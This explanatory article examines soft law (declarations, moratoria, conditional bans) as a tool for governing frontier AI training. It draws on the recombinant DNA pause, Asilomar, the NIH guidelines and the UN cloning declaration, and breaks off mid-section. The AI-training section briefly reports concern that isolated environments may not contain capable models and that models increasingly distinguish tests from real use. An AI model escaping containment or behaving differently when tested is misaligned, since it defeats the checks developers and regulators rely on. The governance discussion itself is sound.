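# International soft law for frontier AI development and its precedents in biotechnology

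## What soft law is and what it would have to govern in AI training

Soft law consists of international texts that state rules or expectations but create no legal obligation. It includes declarations, codes of conduct, recommendations and the resolutions of international bodies. Scientists and governments have used such texts since the 1970s to slow or stop particular kinds of biological work, from moving genes between species to cloning human beings. Since 2023, researchers, officials and campaigners have proposed similar tools to govern the training of frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

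Whether soft law would be suited to governing AI training depends on how rules without legal force can work and on what happens in a training run, the computation that sets a model's internal numbers.

### Treaties, statutes, company policies and the space between them

A treaty binds states only once they ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened the first AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Eighteen countries and the European Union had signed by March 2026, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), but the treaty still had no binding force. National law can come faster because one legislature can pass it, and that country's courts can enforce it, but it mostly applies only within the country, and many places have none. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that half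 of the countries it covered had no binding AI law of their own. France and Germany are in that half, but they fall under European Union law. Japan, Switzerland and South Africa had only guidance, a code of practice or a bill that had not been passed.

A company policy is weaker in another way, because the firm that writes it can change it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI laboratories design their own safety commitments, define the risks they address and choose the tests. Legislators can regulate parts of this arrangement. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers of frontier models to report incidents, but it gives officials no power over the decision to deploy a model.

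Soft law lies somewhere between these, and legal scholars have argued for decades over its borders. Prosper Weil held that obligations of this kind are "simply not law at all". But drafters often make instruments nonbinding on purpose, and *Soft Law* (2009) treats such instruments as more than moral or political directives. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) counts as soft law both nonbinding rules that shape how states interpret their binding ones and promises that create expectations about future conduct. It describes a spectrum from treaties to plain politics, and gives SALT II, the arms agreement that US President Carter signed with the Soviet Union in 1979, as an example that is difficult to classify. The United States never ratified it and the Reagan administration disclaimed any legal duty under it, but each side followed its rules for several years on the understanding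 that the other would too.

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that an agreement can be soft because it imposes no firm obligation, because its wording is vague, or because it authorizes no outside body to interpret and enforce it. On this account, a ratified treaty with vague wording is softer than it looks. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, explain disagreement over what counts as soft law by differences in perspective. A judge has to treat a text as binding or not, whereas negotiators can adjust all three qualities. The judge's test is enough for classifying instruments, but precision and outside oversight matter more for predicting whether an instrument will work.

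### How a text without legal force can change what people do

Nobody can sue over a breach of soft law, so it has an effect only when people, such as legislators, have some other reason to act on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) traces the definition of an AI system in the European Union's AI Act to a recommendation of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. A law against an activity has to describe it, and governments can avoid arguing over the description by using one that several of them have already accepted.

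Funders and journals can do something similar with research. A funder can make a grant conditional on following an international guideline, so a scientist who ignores the guideline loses the money even if the guideline is not legally binding. A journal can reject a paper for the same reason. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen's *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* uses the term broadly, counting ethical conditions for publication as soft law in their own right, along with insurers' requirements and laboratory procedures. Funders and journals can influence academic scientists, who depend on grants and publications. They have much less influence over companies that pay for their own research and need not publish it, and such companies train most frontier models.

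A state that breaks its word also damages its reputation, which makes other states less willing to make agreements with it. Guzman and Meyer think that this penalty applies to both soft law and treaties, but is larger for treaties. One reason they give for choosing soft law anyway is what they call loss avoidance. When a firm breaks a contract, the damages go to the injured party, but when a state loses its reputation, nobody gains what it lost, and retaliation hurts both sides. A treaty therefore deters more breaches than soft law does, but each breach that still happens destroys more value.

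Some invented numbers illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose that a treaty has a 10% chance of breach and the violator would lose 10 units of reputation, while a declaration has a 20% chance of breach and the violator would lose 4. The expected loss of reputation is 1.0 under the treaty and 0.8 under the declaration. If a breach also does 1 unit of net harm to the parties, the expected totals are 1.1 and 1.0, so the declaration is better. If the harm is 5 units, the totals are 1.5 and 1.8, so the treaty is better. On this theory, the case for soft law is strongest where breaches are tolerable. For an activity whose critics fear catastrophe, the same reasoning favors a treaty, if states can get one.

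Another of Guzman and Meyer's explanations fits new technology better. States may doubt that today's rule will still be a good one tomorrow, and a soft instrument lets some of them openly depart from it and lead others to follow, more easily than through formal renegotiation. All of this assumes that states can see what other parties are doing. Guzman and Meyer concede that they often cannot, in which case concern for reputation does very little to deter violations.

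A soft text can also come before a treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 without legal force, and binding human rights treaties followed. Wallach and colleagues see this as a way for states to try out commitments before formalising them. Chatham House's *Influence of soft law grows in international governance* (2021) describes a more gradual route, in which a principle wins wide acceptance and states begin to treat it as a legal obligation. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the computer scientist expected no treaty from that year's AI summit in India but thought that such meetings help countries coordinate informally. Soft law does not always lead to binding law, and states also write it to undermine existing agreements they dislike. Shaffer and Pollack's main example comes from biotechnology, the dispute between the United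 States and the European Union over genetically modified food.

The standard complaint about soft law is that it lets governments look active. Darapaneni and colleagues list this among its uses, since it provides a venue in which a state that will not legislate "can appear to govern". The international lawyer Jan Klabbers went further and called soft-law tools harmful, in part because officials can use them as a smokescreen for exercising power. Defenders answer that compliance is a poor measure of effect, because a state can comply fully with a treaty that requires nothing new, or change a good deal while falling short of an ambitious declaration. Governments may also promise more when they need not worry about enforcement. This defence is fair, but it holds for a particular text only if a laboratory, funder or ministry acted differently after the text appeared, which has to be shown in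 each case.

### Declarations, phased moratoria and safety-conditioned prohibitions

Suppose biologists learn to alter a soil bacterium so that it spreads across farmland on its own. People who want to restrain its use have three main instruments short of a treaty.

A declaration is a non-binding statement of principles or demands that states, officials or experts adopt. For example, forty agriculture ministers might sign a page stating that nobody should release the bacterium and asking every government to legislate. Declarations vary a good deal in weight, and the ministers' page would count for less than a declaration of the UN General Assembly. The Asia Pacific Forum, a network of human rights institutions, explains that General Assembly declarations are the most authoritative of the UN's soft-law texts. States negotiate them at length, much as they would a treaty.

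A moratorium is an agreed temporary halt to a defined activity. In a phased moratorium, the restrictions relax in planned steps. For example, laboratories studying a bacterium might stop all work on it for a year, then allow experiments with a weakened strain in sealed rooms, and consider outdoor trials only after a review in the third year.

A safety-conditioned prohibition is a ban that lasts until stated safety conditions hold, and sometimes until the public also consents. For example, an international panel might call for a ban on releasing an organism until independent tests show that a second organism can reliably remove it and the affected farming regions vote to accept trials.

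A restriction's lifting condition is the event, date or finding that ends or relaxes it. This condition determines what happens if everybody loses interest. A moratorium with an end date expires unless someone renews it, while a prohibition with conditions stays in place until someone shows that they are met, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to proceed. The instruments also overlap in practice, since a declaration is a kind of document, while moratoriums and prohibitions are kinds of restriction. Experts may well use a declaration to demand a moratorium.

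### How a frontier model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, gives a standard account of how AI models are trained. A model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, the developer's software feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. After enough repetitions, the weights contain patterns that no programmer wrote.

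AI training needs specialised chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations very quickly. Developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips together in data centres that they own or rent, which are buildings with the necessary electricity and cooling. "Compute" means the amount of calculation or the chips that supply it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, including data and skilled staff.

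Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. They then train the model on this data for weeks or months, in a stage called pre-training. A language model is trained mostly to predict what comes next in a text. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but still needs refinement for practical use.

The model then goes through further training, called post-training. Developers may give it worked examples of good answers in some field. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Human raters can judge success, or a program can check whether a calculation is right. Developers alternate training and testing until they are satisfied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and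 to extra computation when people use the finished model. A rule that covered only the long first training run would therefore miss much of the work behind this progress.

When training ends, the developer has a file of weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Staff may use the model inside the company before release. To release it, the developer combines it with filters, tools and an interface. If the weights stay on the company's servers, customers send requests to the model and the company can cut off their access. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download them and no one can recall them. Even without the weights, other developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training a second model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

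### Is the training itself dangerous?

Most product rules apply when a product goes on sale, but some experts want rules for AI to apply earlier, partly because of the risk of theft. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from the evaluation group METR, argues that training is much harder to reverse than release. A company can withdraw a model from the public or stop its own staff from using it, which ends the risks from that use. But once the weights exist, someone may steal them, even if the company never trains the model further.

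A model can also take harmful actions during training, because reinforcement learning now often involves running code and using other software. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training as a stage at which alignment, the degree to which a model behaves as its developers intend, is less certain. The company concluded that frontier training should have no live internet access. It had tightened its controls after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In OpenAI's view, the incident showed that isolated computing environments are not enough on their own to contain highly capable models.

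Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold while it gathered more evidence. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The pause was only company policy, since OpenAI alone decided to stop and set the terms for resuming. It is still significant that a firm with a great deal to lose from delay treated training as a hazard.

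Others would govern release and use. They argue that criminals can only do harm with models they can access, and that a rule at the training stage blocks useful applications before anyone knows what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly supports this view. It judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, and warned that governments which act too early may impose ineffective or even harmful measures. It also warned that waiting for conclusive proof is dangerous. The report's evidence ended in December 2025, seven months before the Hugging Face incident. It also found that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which weakens any policy that relies on a test just before release. Much of the dispute depends on whether developers can keep a model contained and its weights secure. Control at release is sensible if they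 can, but comes too late if they cannot.

### Five questions for any restriction

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security arrangements by their purpose, powers, governance and record of breaches. Soft law needs slightly different criteria, because a grand title can make a text seem more restrictive than it is.

1. What exact act does the text restrict? A call to stop "dangerous AI" names nothing that an engineer could recognise. Training offers several candidates, such as starting a first run above a set amount of compute or continuing reinforcement learning after a worrying test, and a rule against one leaves the others free.

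2. Whom does it address? The recommendations on AI from the OECD and from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, are addressed chiefly to governments, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* notes. Companies do most of the training, so a government has to pass the demand on.

3. What lifts the restriction? It may be a date, a vote or a technical finding. A finding needs someone with the standing to make it, and a text that names no such person invites each side to announce its own.

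4. Who could notice a breach? Legal force does not settle this. The Biological Weapons Convention is a binding treaty without a formal process for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Verification, the means by which others check that a party is keeping its promise, poses different problems in a laboratory and in a data centre.

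5. Who loses by complying? A scientist who postpones one experiment among many may lose little. A company that halts a training run has idle chips and competitors who may not have halted, and its government may worry about a rival state. Treaty-makers sometimes soften such losses: the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons supports its members' peaceful chemistry. The drafters of a declaration seldom have anything comparable to offer.

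## The recombinant DNA pause and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another and put the result into a living cell, which copied the combined DNA each time it divided. They called the joined material recombinant DNA. The receiving cell was usually the bacterium *E. coli*, and the added DNA was often carried into it on a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, puts the added DNA at less than one part in a thousand of the bacterium's total.

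The worry about putting foreign genes into *E. coli* was that many strains live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to insert genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that the course's teacher, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg to insist that the work stop, and that Mertz gave up the plan. Two years later Herbert Boyer announced that he and Stanley Cohen had made recombinant plasmids by a method simple enough for many laboratories to copy. Scientists who heard him voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy formed a committee under Berg.

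### The letter of July 1974

The committee answered with an open letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- Type 1 was making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. It included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless the combination already existed in nature.
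- Type 2 was joining DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that replicates by itself.

Many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses, so the committee asked for care in experiments with animal DNA in general, but not for a pause. All other experiments could continue. Unlike most calls for restraint, the letter was specific enough for biologists to tell whether a planned experiment was on the list.

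The condition for lifting the halt was much looser. It was to last until somebody had "better evaluated" the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. It had no end date, whereas the 2023 letter on pausing AI training asked for six months. But the committee also called for an international meeting in early 1975, which in practice gave the halt a review date. The signatories admitted that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that the halt might prevent some worthwhile experiments from ever happening. Several of them, including Berg, Boyer and Cohen, worked in the field they were warning about, as did some of the scientists who later warned against making mirror bacteria.

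Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, and the National Library of Medicine, in *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, both report that scientists universally adhered to the moratorium. Berg's committee had no inspectors, so this can only mean that no violation came to light. That is still a good record for a request with no penalty attached, although the request was fairly easy to follow because it lasted seven months and left most of the field open.

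### Asilomar and the end of the halt

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove, California. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), 150 people attended, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 representatives of the press and four lawyers. Their main task was to decide whether the pause should end.

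The conference participants decided that most of the work should go ahead behind safeguards. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out two principles, that scientists should build containment into the design of each experiment and that they should match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels of containment, from ordinary clean laboratory practice to sealed rooms with air locks and compulsory showers. Since the risk estimates were little better than guesses, they wanted protection to start high and change as knowledge improved.

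This scheme allowed much of the work that the 1974 letter had stopped, subject to conditions. Scientists could join animal virus DNA to a plasmid, for example, if they worked at the second-highest containment level and used bacteria that grew poorly outside the laboratory. The scheme still ruled out experiments with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, experiments with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products. The organisers' statement passed, but Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter, voted against it, as did the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg.

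The most original idea at the meeting was biological containment, which meant weakening the bacteria so that they would die if they escaped. Participants thought this could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. It also gave researchers a way to help ease the restrictions, since developing safer strains helped open up the experiments that required them.

### The NIH guidelines and one experiment under them

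The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, used the Asilomar recommendations as a stopgap while its advisory committee wrote detailed rules. Most of the scientists who wrote in to criticise an early draft thought it too lax. The agency's director, Donald Fredrickson, held a public hearing in February 1976 and issued the guidelines on 23 June. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalls that by then the voluntary agreements from Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists", so he could not have waited much longer.

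The guidelines assigned each permitted experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. P1 was standard laboratory practice. P2 added precautions such as safety cabinets for work that throws droplets into the air. P3 required a controlled-access laboratory with inward airflow, and P4 required an isolated facility of the kind used for the most dangerous known germs. EK1 meant using K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human bowel. At EK2, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory, and at EK3 tests in animals had to confirm this.

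In 1977, the simplest way for a biologist with an NIH grant to study a single chicken gene was to begin with a "shotgun" experiment, cutting up all of the chicken's DNA and putting the mixed fragments into bacteria. Because nobody knew at this stage which bacterium had received which fragment, and some fragments might carry harmful genes, the experiment required P3 physical containment and EK2 biological containment (Singer, 1977, *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*). The biologist had to describe the hazards and precautions in the grant application, a university committee had to certify the laboratory, and NIH reviewers checked the biologist's judgement. By January 1977, NIH had certified only one crippled bacterial strain, for use with either of two plasmids, and one modified virus as a carrier.

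Next the biologist picks out the colony that contains the gene. Once rigorous tests give sufficient evidence that the colony carries nothing harmful, the work can move down to P2 and EK1. If the biologist purifies the gene to 99% before putting it into bacteria, and shows that no harmful genes are present, the work can start one step lower on either scale, at P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Each experiment thus had its own condition for reducing containment, and the researcher could produce the evidence to meet it.

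The starting level depended mainly on how closely the DNA's source was related to humans, and on whether it could cause disease.

| Source of DNA in a shotgun experiment with *E. coli* | Containment required in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Harmless plants and simpler organisms such as yeast | P2 with EK1 |
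| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

In practice, the requirements in the first row were close to a ban. No EK3 system existed yet, so anyone working with the full DNA of humans or monkeys needed one of the few P4 facilities. NIH also kept the list of outright prohibitions and added the deliberate release of any organism containing recombinant DNA.

### How the rules loosened

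Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed revision within six months of their appearance. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the K-12 strain was to cause an epidemic. In June 1977 specialists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the strain was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

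NIH had promised to revise its 1976 guidelines frequently, but they barely changed for two and a half years. It had set no procedure for revision, so every change became a fight over process. Opponents also filed lawsuits, one to stop all recombinant DNA research and another to block an experiment meant to measure the risk. Blocking the experiment would have cut off evidence for either relaxing or tightening the rules. In March 1978, a court refused to block it.

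The revision of December 1978 lowered most containment levels and exempted the experiments that seemed safest. It also added the missing procedure for changing the guidelines. Anyone could propose a change, NIH would publish it for comment, and the advisory committee would debate it in public. NIH then relaxed the rules quickly. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), it lowered the physical requirements for many K-12 experiments in January 1980, when about 80% of all studies used that strain, and exempted research with it in July 1981. That year David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code. In February 1982 the committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a simpler version that remained mandatory at institutions with NIH money.

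By 1983, according to Talbot, scientists had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. This record supports the decision to relax the restrictions, but it cannot show that the pause prevented an accident. It is equally consistent with the early fears having been exaggerated.

### Whom the guidelines bound, and who broke them

The guidelines were not law, but they bound NIH's own laboratories and the scientists it funded, and the penalty for disobedience was the loss of that funding. Other federal agencies soon applied them to their own grantees, but private companies did not have to follow them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 alone, some of which would have covered industry, but none reached the floor of either house. In January 1980, NIH added a section inviting companies to register their experiments voluntarily.

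Johnson reports that most firms had decided to comply. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* states that federal agencies compelled private laboratories to follow the rules, but Johnson and Talbot, both writing at the time, describe industry's compliance as voluntary. Some firms, however, had to obey local laws. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It later allowed the research under the NIH rules with a few additions. Several other towns and two states also made the guidelines mandatory.

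The best-documented breach involved researchers covered by the NIH rules. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing other groups to clone the insulin gene. He used a plasmid that he believed NIH had approved, but NIH had not yet certified it. According to Yi, the San Francisco scientists discovered the mistake on 4 February and kept working with the clones, which they eventually destroyed. The university investigated only after rumours began to circulate. The published insulin experiment later came under suspicion too, because the team had finished it only three weeks after NIH certified the plasmid named in the paper. An observer who spent months in Boyer's laboratory at the same university wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

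Boyer's new company, Genentech, found a legal way around the restrictions. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, so the company hired chemists to build an artificial gene instead. The guidelines were strict about natural DNA because it might carry unknown viral or animal genes. A gene assembled from chemicals carried none, so Genentech avoided the hazard as well as the rule. The San Francisco case is more worrying for anyone hoping to rely on grant conditions, because the scientists involved had much to gain from working quickly and, for a while, nobody was checking on them.

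### Adoption abroad

Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow the NIH guidelines. Britain wrote its own guidelines, which did not ban any experiment outright and were somewhat stricter than the American rules at the lower levels of physical containment. Fredrickson compares the British approach to common law, with minimum rules that would grow case by case, whereas the Americans wrote an extensive code.

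Competition was a motive alongside safety. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how European delegates to the conference, reporting to their governments in July 1975, proposed a high-risk containment laboratory in Heidelberg and argued that it was urgent if Europe wanted to keep up with the United States. Unlike a flat ban, graded containment gave countries a reason to build such laboratories, because those that invested in safe facilities could do experiments that others could not.

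### Who set the agenda

Many scientists remember Asilomar as a model of responsibility, but critics such as J. Benjamin Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, who study the relations between science and democracy, object to the model. Yi summarises the common criticism as being that the participants treated a social question as a technical one and left out people whom the technology might affect. In a 2015 piece, Hurlbut, Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha saw the later public battles over genetically modified crops as citizens reopening questions that Asilomar had closed.

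Much in the record supports the critics. Baltimore told the opening session that military uses and the genetic engineering of humans were out of bounds. The planners considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over the direction of research, but did not. The agenda also left out money. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause that both men had endorsed, and most attendees did not know. Berg knew, and worried that publicity about the patent would derail the talks on safety. Cohen maintained that he would not profit personally.

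The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected instead to what came afterwards, because NIH paid for most of the research it was now supposed to restrain.

Defenders reply that 150 people could agree on anything in under four days only because the agenda was narrow. Baltimore excluded human engineering because he thought its ethics and politics could obscure the discussion of biohazards. As for weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibited them, and the US arms control agency confirmed in 1975 that the ban covered recombinant DNA. NIH later opened up the process by holding public hearings and, in 1978, enlarging its advisory committee to 25 voting members, at least six of them with expertise in fields such as law, ethics or public health. According to the National Library of Medicine, self-regulation avoided potential problems and left researchers as free as possible.

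The Cambridge episode is the closest thing to a test of whether the Asilomar safeguards could survive public scrutiny. The city's review board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, and none of its members had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they endorsed roughly what the scientists had proposed. This suggests that the safeguards could survive such scrutiny, and it undercuts the idea that lay people could not have handled the subject in 1975. The strongest part of the criticism, however, is about who chooses the questions, which cannot be settled by any safety record.

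### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 scientists and scholars returned to the Monterey area for a three-day summit called The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025) explains that participants spent the next three months drafting and revising separate texts, which the organisers called entreaties, instead of agreeing a joint statement. They published 27 entreaties, each of which needed the endorsement of only 10% of attendees. An entreaty therefore shows that a proposal had some support, but not that the meeting as a whole endorsed it.

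The subjects were much broader than in 1975. One text condemns biological weapons. Yousif Shamoo, a biochemist at Rice, thought this was necessary because states and others had defied the convention that once seemed to settle the matter. Another text proposes ways to judge the risk of releasing engineered organisms into the environment, which the 1976 guidelines had prohibited.

A third text, on AI tools for biology, borrows the idea of graded containment. It sets out tiers of access to data that resemble the biosafety levels laboratories now use. Its drafters had discussed Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, whose developers had left viruses known to infect humans out of the training data. Within a month of publication, a user had restored the missing data and posted the altered model online.

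## The United Nations declaration on human cloning

The organisers of Asilomar kept the engineering of human beings off their agenda. Governments took up one part of that subject, human cloning, in 1997, when scientists in Edinburgh announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. They had removed the DNA-carrying nucleus from one sheep's egg, fused the egg with a body cell from another sheep and applied an electric pulse to start it dividing. Greely (2020) recalls in *Human reproductive cloning* that public discussion turned immediately to cloned people.

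A human embryo made in this way could have two uses. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place it in a womb to grow into a child. In research cloning, often called therapeutic cloning, scientists would take stem cells from the embryo when it is five or six days old, which destroys it, hoping to grow tissue that a patient's immune system would not reject. Almost all governments opposed reproductive cloning, but they were divided over research cloning, largely because they disagreed about the moral status of an embryo.

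### The 1997 declaration

In November 1997 UNESCO's member states unanimously adopted the *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997), which avoided the dispute. Article 11 states that practices contrary to human dignity, "such as reproductive cloning of human beings, shall not be permitted". It calls on states to cooperate in identifying such practices and to take measures against them, but does not mention research cloning. UNESCO described the declaration as a moral commitment by states, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it a year later.

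The Council of Europe went further in 1998 with a binding protocol against cloning human beings, but only 23 of its 47 members had ratified it by 2016 (Langlois, 2017, *The global governance of human cloning*).

### From two rival treaties to a declaration

In August 2001 France and Germany asked the General Assembly to negotiate a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning. Their proposal left out research cloning, although both countries had already outlawed it at home. *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, a history by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, explains that they thought a full ban could not win consensus. They wanted to secure the ban that everyone accepted and return to harder questions later. Under the treaty, any country could still have banned research cloning for itself.

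The United States, Spain and the Vatican, which has observer status at the UN, wanted a treaty against both reproductive and research cloning. An American delegate called the production of cloned embryos for destruction "an equal affront to human life and dignity", as quoted in *Franco-German Partial-Cloning Ban Faces Broad Opposition at UN* by C-Fam, a campaign group that shared this view. To those who held it, a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would have implied that research cloning was acceptable.

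By autumn 2002 about 40 countries wanted the treaty to ban research cloning, enough to prevent consensus. The Netherlands suggested a five-year moratorium on research cloning, but this did not resolve the dispute. Early in 2003 the German parliament told its delegation to change its position, because many members disliked a treaty that seemed to approve research they had banned. Belgium and other supporters of the research also hardened their position, proposing wording that would explicitly affirm research cloning. In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter.

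A year later the committee had two draft resolutions, one from Costa Rica and one from Belgium, each for a different treaty. On 19 November 2004 it avoided a vote on them by agreeing to work on a declaration instead, starting from an Italian text. The Center for Genetics and Society called the switch "little more than a face-saving measure".

### One clause with two readings

In its key clause, the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (General Assembly resolution 59/280, 2005) calls on governments to outlaw human cloning in every form "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" could mean "because", in which case the clause covers all human cloning, or "to the extent that", in which case it covers only the forms that are incompatible with dignity and the protection of life, and each government can decide which those are.

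Delegates read the declaration either as calling for a ban on all human cloning or as leaving room for research cloning. The American delegate welcomed a call to prohibit every form of human cloning. Russia's delegate also voted for the text in committee, but hoped that states would allow research cloning. South Africa abstained and argued that research cloning was consistent with the declaration, since its purpose was to protect human life. One diplomat told The Scientist that the ambiguity was intentional (*UN bans reproductive cloning*).

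Belgium tried to change the text in committee on 18 February 2005. According to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005), its proposal to replace the key clause lost by 55 votes to 52. But Belgium won a vote, by 59 to 47, to quote Article 11 of the 1997 declaration in the preamble. The final text names reproductive cloning only in that quotation, though its operative clauses cover genetic engineering, the exploitation of women, and research funding for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

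The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent. Fewer than half of the UN's members had voted for it. Britain, South Korea and China all voted against, and the United Nations summarised their explanations:

- Britain called the declaration weak and non-binding, and said it would not affect the country's strong support for stem cell research. In committee its delegate had added that Britain would continue to permit research cloning.
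- South Korea said that the text was not binding and would not affect its future position on research cloning.
- China said that readers could misunderstand the text as covering all cloning. It would keep opposing reproductive cloning and strictly controlling research cloning.

All three governments opposed reproductive cloning, the main concern in 1997, so their votes do not show resistance to banning it. A country's vote also did not reliably match its own policy. Norway and Canada had banned both kinds of cloning but still voted no. Norway did so because it would accept a declaration only by consensus. Germany voted yes, but its delegate said after the committee vote that this was not a day to celebrate.

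### Laws and laboratories after the vote

The Assembly asked states to legislate "without delay", but it set up no reporting system and set no review date. Many of the relevant laws already existed. The annex to UNESCO's *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning* (2008) lists a German law from 1990, a Japanese one from 2000, an Australian one from 2002, and French and Canadian ones from 2004. Israel had imposed a five-year moratorium on human cloning in 1998 and extended it in 2004 for another five years.

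Some countries did legislate in the three years after the vote, but not in a pattern that points to the declaration.

| Country | Vote in March 2005 | Law that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | For | Banned all human cloning in 2006 |
| Australia | For | Kept its ban on reproductive cloning but allowed research cloning under licence in 2006 |
| Algeria | Abstained | Banned all forms of cloning in 2008 |
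| Brazil | Against | Banned human cloning 16 days after the vote |
| Czech Republic | Against | Banned reproductive cloning and the creation of embryos for research in 2006 |

Chile passed the kind of law the declaration's supporters wanted, but so did two countries that had voted against it. Brazil was debating its bill before the vote. Australia relaxed its law less than two years after voting for the declaration.

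The United States, the most prominent supporter of a full ban, did not pass one at home. Scientific American's *A Patchwork of Laws* attributes this to the same split that had blocked the treaty, between those who wanted to ban all cloning and those who wanted to ban only reproductive cloning. A bill to ban all cloning had already failed twice since 2001 when a senator reintroduced it nine days after the UN vote.

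Research cloning continued, with setbacks unrelated to the UN. When delegates voted, a South Korean team under Hwang Woo Suk appeared to have cloned human embryos and obtained stem cells from them. By December 2005 the work had turned out to be fraudulent. The first real success came in 2013, when Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon cloned human embryos and made two stem cell lines. Other laboratories soon repeated the work. By then researchers could make similar cells much more easily by reprogramming ordinary skin cells, without eggs or embryos. Greely thinks that this cast doubt on the value of research cloning, the subject of the dispute that had prevented a treaty.

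### The cloned babies nobody could examine

Several people announced that they would clone a human being, mostly before the declaration. The physicist Richard Seed said in 1998 that he would do it, but Greely found no sign that he had done anything. The fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos each claimed to have started pregnancies with cloned embryos, but neither announced a birth.

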